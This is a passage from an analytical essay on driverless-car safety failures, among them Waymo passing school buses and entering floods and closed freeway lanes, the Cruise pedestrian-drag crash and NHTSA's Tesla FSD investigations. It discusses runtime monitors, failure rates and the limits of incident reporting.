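The Austin district had documented 19 incidents by 20 November. It asked Waymo not to operate while students were getting on and off buses, which would have removed most of the hazard without changing the software. The district told CBS News that Waymo refused (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). The district had recorded a 20th incident by 1 December, after the fix, and Education Week (2026) reported a total of 23 by late January.

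One of the later incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the independent US accident investigator, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

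The November fix changed how the car weighed waiting against clearing the path, so it could not prevent this error. In STPA terms, the unsafe control action was the same but the causal scenario was new, because the car now received wrong information from a remote assistant. A monitor that forbade passing a bus whenever a detector saw an extended stop arm would have covered both causes. However, a false detection could then leave the car stuck, and remote assistance exists partly to resolve such cases.

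NHTSA opened a recall query on 6 November 2026. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the query covers 2,895 cars and will examine whether the fix was adequate, because most of the reported incidents happened after the fix was completed. These incidents show that the hazard remained, but not that the fix made the cars worse. The fault was active for about two months before the fix, and almost a year passed between the fix and the query, so even a much lower rate could produce more incidents in total.

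Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026. This is some evidence of improvement, although schools were closed for part of that time and Waymo did not say how many stopped buses its vehicles had encountered. If they had encountered 300 without a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as 1 per cent (by the rule of three, at 95 per cent confidence). As of mid-November 2026, NHTSA had not announced a result.

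### Waymo and flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. Waymo reported in its NHTSA filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The water swept the car into a creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026).

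The car had detected the water, so another flood monitor would have helped only if it also changed the car's response. Popov and colleagues' models had pointed to the same kind of failure, in which the car perceives a hazard correctly but responds wrongly. Waymo did not explain in its filing why the car continued.

Waymo restricted its operations on the same day. It used weather data and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. It then recalled all 3,791 cars with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems and told NHTSA that it was still developing a final remedy. The restriction narrowed the operational design domain, which a maker can do in hours because it does not have to change or retest the driving software. But such a restriction works only if the maker can predict where the excluded condition will occur.

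The prediction failed a month later in Atlanta. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026) that streets had flooded before the weather service issued a flash flood advisory. One of the newspaper's journalists was in a Waymo that got stuck three times. The car first tried to pull over for safety and ended up in a flooded church car park. It then drove into water on a road at normal speed, and later took the deeper of two lanes under a bridge.

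The car park shows a weakness of minimal-risk manoeuvres. Pulling over is safe only if the place where the car stops is safe, and heavy rain can flood the road and the places beside it at the same time. The newspaper also asked how a car would respond to flooding not caused by weather, such as a burst water main, but Waymo did not answer. Weather data would not predict such a flood, so the car would have to recognise the water and respond correctly on its own.

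Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta and five other cities in May. It suspended service again in San Francisco on 18 November 2026, after several robotaxis that could not get through flooded streets caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Waymo was therefore still relying on suspensions to deal with floods seven months after the San Antonio incident. Suspending service effectively protects cars that have not yet left the depot, but those already on the road still have to reach a safe place.

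### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in 2025. It stopped these rides and recalled 3,871 cars after seven of its cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May 2026. According to the filing, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the cars were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first possible cause resembles the school bus fault, because in both cases a rule that was sensible by itself overrode a more important one.

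A software update allowed the cars back on freeways from July. On 5 November, three of them entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police cars holding back traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026), the DMV noted that the new incidents came despite an earlier restriction and corrective actions. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the construction zones and also suspended freeway rides in other states.

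The ban will last until Waymo demonstrates "effective corrective actions", as Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the DMV. That condition doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate. Even at a rate of 1 per cent, a fleet that passed 100 closed zones a day would enter one a day on average. By the rule of three, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 correct responses in a row, with the same software and a representative mix of closures.

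### Cruise and the pull-over manoeuvre

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to about 7 miles per hour.

Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month. In its filing, it blamed the collision detection software, which could make a car pull over after a crash when it should have stayed in place. The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that the car had classified the collision as a side impact. A side camera had the pedestrian's legs in view, but the software did not identify or track her.

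Pulling over after a light scrape with another vehicle is usually a good idea because it clears the lane, but with a person under the car it is an unsafe control action of the "provided when unsafe" type. An analyst who treated the pull-over only as a safeguard would not have looked for this hazard. Giving the manoeuvre its own rows in the STPA table, just like braking or steering, would make the analyst ask when pulling over is dangerous and how the car would detect this.

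Cruise changed the software so that its cars would stay still after such a crash. Staying still can also be dangerous, for instance when the car is on fire or blocking an ambulance. The software also needs a rule for when it cannot tell what the car hit. Cruise's original design allowed the car to move unless the software detected a reason not to. A more cautious design would require evidence that nobody is under or beside the car before it moves.

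Test mileage would probably not have revealed this hazard. Cruise estimated that, without the fix, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven about 5 million miles without a driver, so the expected number of such collisions over that distance is 0.05 to 0.5. Engineers could have looked for the hazard without any test driving by asking what the pull-over would do after each type of collision.

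California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that October, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise therefore never drove enough miles with the fix to show how well it worked.

### Tesla and reduced visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system, so the driver must supervise it at all times. Tesla described version 12, which most customers received in 2024, as a single end-to-end neural network for city streets, but outsiders cannot check what else the software contains. NHTSA's investigations cover all versions of FSD, including older ones with more conventional programming.

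NHTSA opened its investigation into reduced visibility in October 2024 as a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million cars. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes the alleged defect broadly, as a failure of the system's engineering controls to react appropriately to poor visibility. By the time NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, it had narrowed the allegation to a runtime monitor, which it calls the degradation detection system. This monitor is supposed to detect when the cameras' visibility is no longer good enough and warn the driver.

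Tesla introduced the monitor when it began removing radar from its cars in 2021. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) expresses concern that the monitor, "both as originally deployed and later updated", does not detect glare and airborne obscurants such as dust, or warn the driver properly. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

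This looks like a common-cause failure. FSD relies only on cameras, so glare can hide the vehicle ahead from the driving software. If the monitor judges visibility from the same images, it has to detect that information is missing, which is harder than detecting an object. NHTSA has not published how the monitor works, so the exact link between the two failures is unknown.

Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, one day after submitting a crash report on a fatal collision from November 2023. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes NHTSA had identified. Even preventing all three would be a weak result, and Tesla claimed much less than prevention. The fatal crash happened before the general release of version 12, so FSD was probably not yet using the end-to-end network.

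The nine crashes do not show how often the monitor fails. When it warns a driver in time, the driver can take over, and there is usually no crash to report. A collection of crashes will therefore consist mostly of failed warnings, even if the monitor works in 99 per cent of cases. To calculate a detection rate, NHTSA would also need the number of timely warnings. To calculate precision, it would need the number of unnecessary warnings as well.

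NHTSA asked Tesla for some of the missing data in a letter dated 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, to alert the driver and to disengage, which are the stages of a monitor's time budget. It also asked which conditions the system cannot recognise and requested monthly mileage for each driving mode.

During an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla claimed that a method it calls direct photon counting eliminates the problem of glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it, and in its July letter it asked for test results. That letter is the latest published step in the investigation, and NHTSA has not yet concluded that there is a defect.

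### Tesla and traffic violations

In October 2025, NHTSA also opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD's traffic violations. Sina's news article *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) reports that it covers about 2.88 million cars and that the violations include running red lights and entering oncoming lanes. The investigation started from 58 incident reports, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

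NHTSA noted in its opening document that several Teslas had made the same error at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and that Tesla had since dealt with the problem there. When a failure recurs at one place, engineers can return to it and look for the cause. But a fix for one junction may leave the same weakness at others with similar signals. To judge such a fix, NHTSA would have to know whether Tesla corrected a map entry, retrained the network or did something else.

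A monitor that detects red lights independently of FSD could directly address the red-light violations. The reports do not establish whether FSD misread the signals or read them correctly and drove on, and the monitor's design would depend on which happened. The investigation is a preliminary evaluation, which is an early step and not a finding of a defect.

### Crash rates of driverless fleets

Waymo has had recalls, but its crash rates look much better than those of human drivers. In the latest figures, reported by Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company claims 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. Potter doesn't give the mileage. NPR reported slightly different company figures a year earlier, when the fleet had driven more than 100 million miles.

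Two older studies documented their methods in more detail. Kusano and colleagues, all Waymo employees, published a comparison in 2025 based on 56.7 million driverless miles. In 2024, researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles.

| Comparison | Miles | Compared with | Reported reduction | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Re and Waymo, 2024 | 25.3 million | Insurance claims against human drivers | 88% in property damage claims, 92% in injury claims | Insurer and Waymo |
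| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | 56.7 million | Human crash rates in the same cities | 85% in crashes with serious injuries, 92% in crashes that injured pedestrians | Waymo |
| Company figures in NPR, 2025 | Not stated | Human drivers in Waymo's cities | 91% in crashes with serious injuries, 92% in crashes that injured pedestrians | Waymo |
| Company figures in Potter, 2026 | Not stated | Human-driven vehicles | 95% in serious crashes, 82% in crashes with injuries | Waymo |

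Waymo wrote or co-wrote every comparison in the table, but NPR mentions independent analyses by the website Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI that also suggest its cars are safer. The insurance study uses claims, which Waymo cannot simply reclassify, and both documented studies found large differences. Waymo's cars therefore probably have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the roads they use. The exact percentage depends on the comparison group and on how researchers estimate the number of crashes that human drivers don't report.

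These results do not apply to other companies, whose cars have different software and much less driverless mileage. They also give little information about deaths, which are too rare to compare reliably over these distances, or about driving on freeways, where Waymo has carried passengers only since 2025.

### A low average and a repeated failure

The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year, while the company's crash rate per million miles fell. Both can be true if mileage grew faster than accidents. For example, if the fleet drove four times as far and had three times as many accidents, the rate would fall by a quarter.

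The school bus failures hardly affect the average either. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault over about seven weeks. NPR reports that the fleet drives 2 million miles a week, which works out to about 14 million miles over that period, or about 86 citations per 100 million miles. None of these incidents involved a collision, so they add nothing to the crash rate.

If one illegal pass in 1,000 injured a child, the fault would cause 0.086 injuries per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock put the rate for human drivers at 77 reported injuries over the same distance, and an 82 per cent reduction would lower it to about 14. The fault would raise that figure by less than 1 per cent, which is too small a change to detect in crash statistics.

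For families near a school bus, the rate that matters is how often cars illegally pass the stopped buses they meet. Nobody has published how many stopped buses Waymo's cars meet. If a car met one every 20,000 miles, the fleet would have met about 700 in those seven weeks and illegally passed at least 12 of them, or about one in 60. The calculation shows how a car can have a very good record per mile and still fail often in one particular situation.

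The failure also recurs across cars because a software release gives thousands of them the same fault, whereas one driver who ignores a stop arm doesn't affect how other people drive. A good fix can also reach every car within days.

Human drivers also do poorly in this situation. In the incident of 12 January, only one of the six vehicles that passed the bus was a Waymo. Waymo's Safety Board also considered how often human drivers pass school buses before deciding on the recall. Even if Waymo's cars did better than people on average, the fault was specific and the company could repair it. If a safety case relied only on the average crash rate, engineers would have no reason to look for the fault.

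### What incident reports leave out

NHTSA requires makers to report certain crashes, but that requirement does not cover a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone. The Austin incidents are well documented because the buses carried cameras that recorded vehicles passing illegally. If a robotaxi makes an equally dangerous error at a pedestrian crossing without a camera, the incident may never appear in public records. A large number of reports about one hazard may therefore reflect better monitoring as well as frequent failure.

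The reports also lack exposure data. Calculating a crash rate for glare requires the distance driven in glare. Even the monthly mileage that NHTSA requested from Tesla would not provide this, because it would separate FSD from manual driving but would not break down either by visibility. A fleet that avoids bad weather could have fewer crashes in fog than one that drives in it every day, without being any better at handling fog.

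Investigators also have trouble establishing causes, because they depend mostly on the maker's data and explanations. Only Waymo could trace the first school bus fault to an interaction between two functions. With an end-to-end policy, even the maker may not have such an explanation, and an outside investigator with only a video and a police report cannot rerun the network to test a suspected cause.

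Some records are incomplete because the maker did not collect or label its data consistently. Tesla told NHTSA that internal limitations had prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes in a uniform way, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting. Other information is withheld from the public. Federal records link three more fatal crashes to an active Autopilot or FSD system (Hill and Parkinson, 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*), but redactions limit what readers can learn from those records.

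Cruise's first report to NHTSA on the San Francisco crash did not mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian, although Cruise already knew this. In 2024, Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Anyone relying on the first report would have recorded a collision initiated by a human driver and missed the hazard in the pull-over manoeuvre.

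The Tesla investigation raises the question of what engineers knew before the crashes. Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the July letter describes as particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. NHTSA has asked for the messages, tests and safety assessments connected with it. The document's contents are not public, so it is not evidence that Tesla ignored a warning. But if Tesla's engineers had already identified glare as a hazard, the problem would be more in how the company acted on their analysis than in how complete the analysis was.
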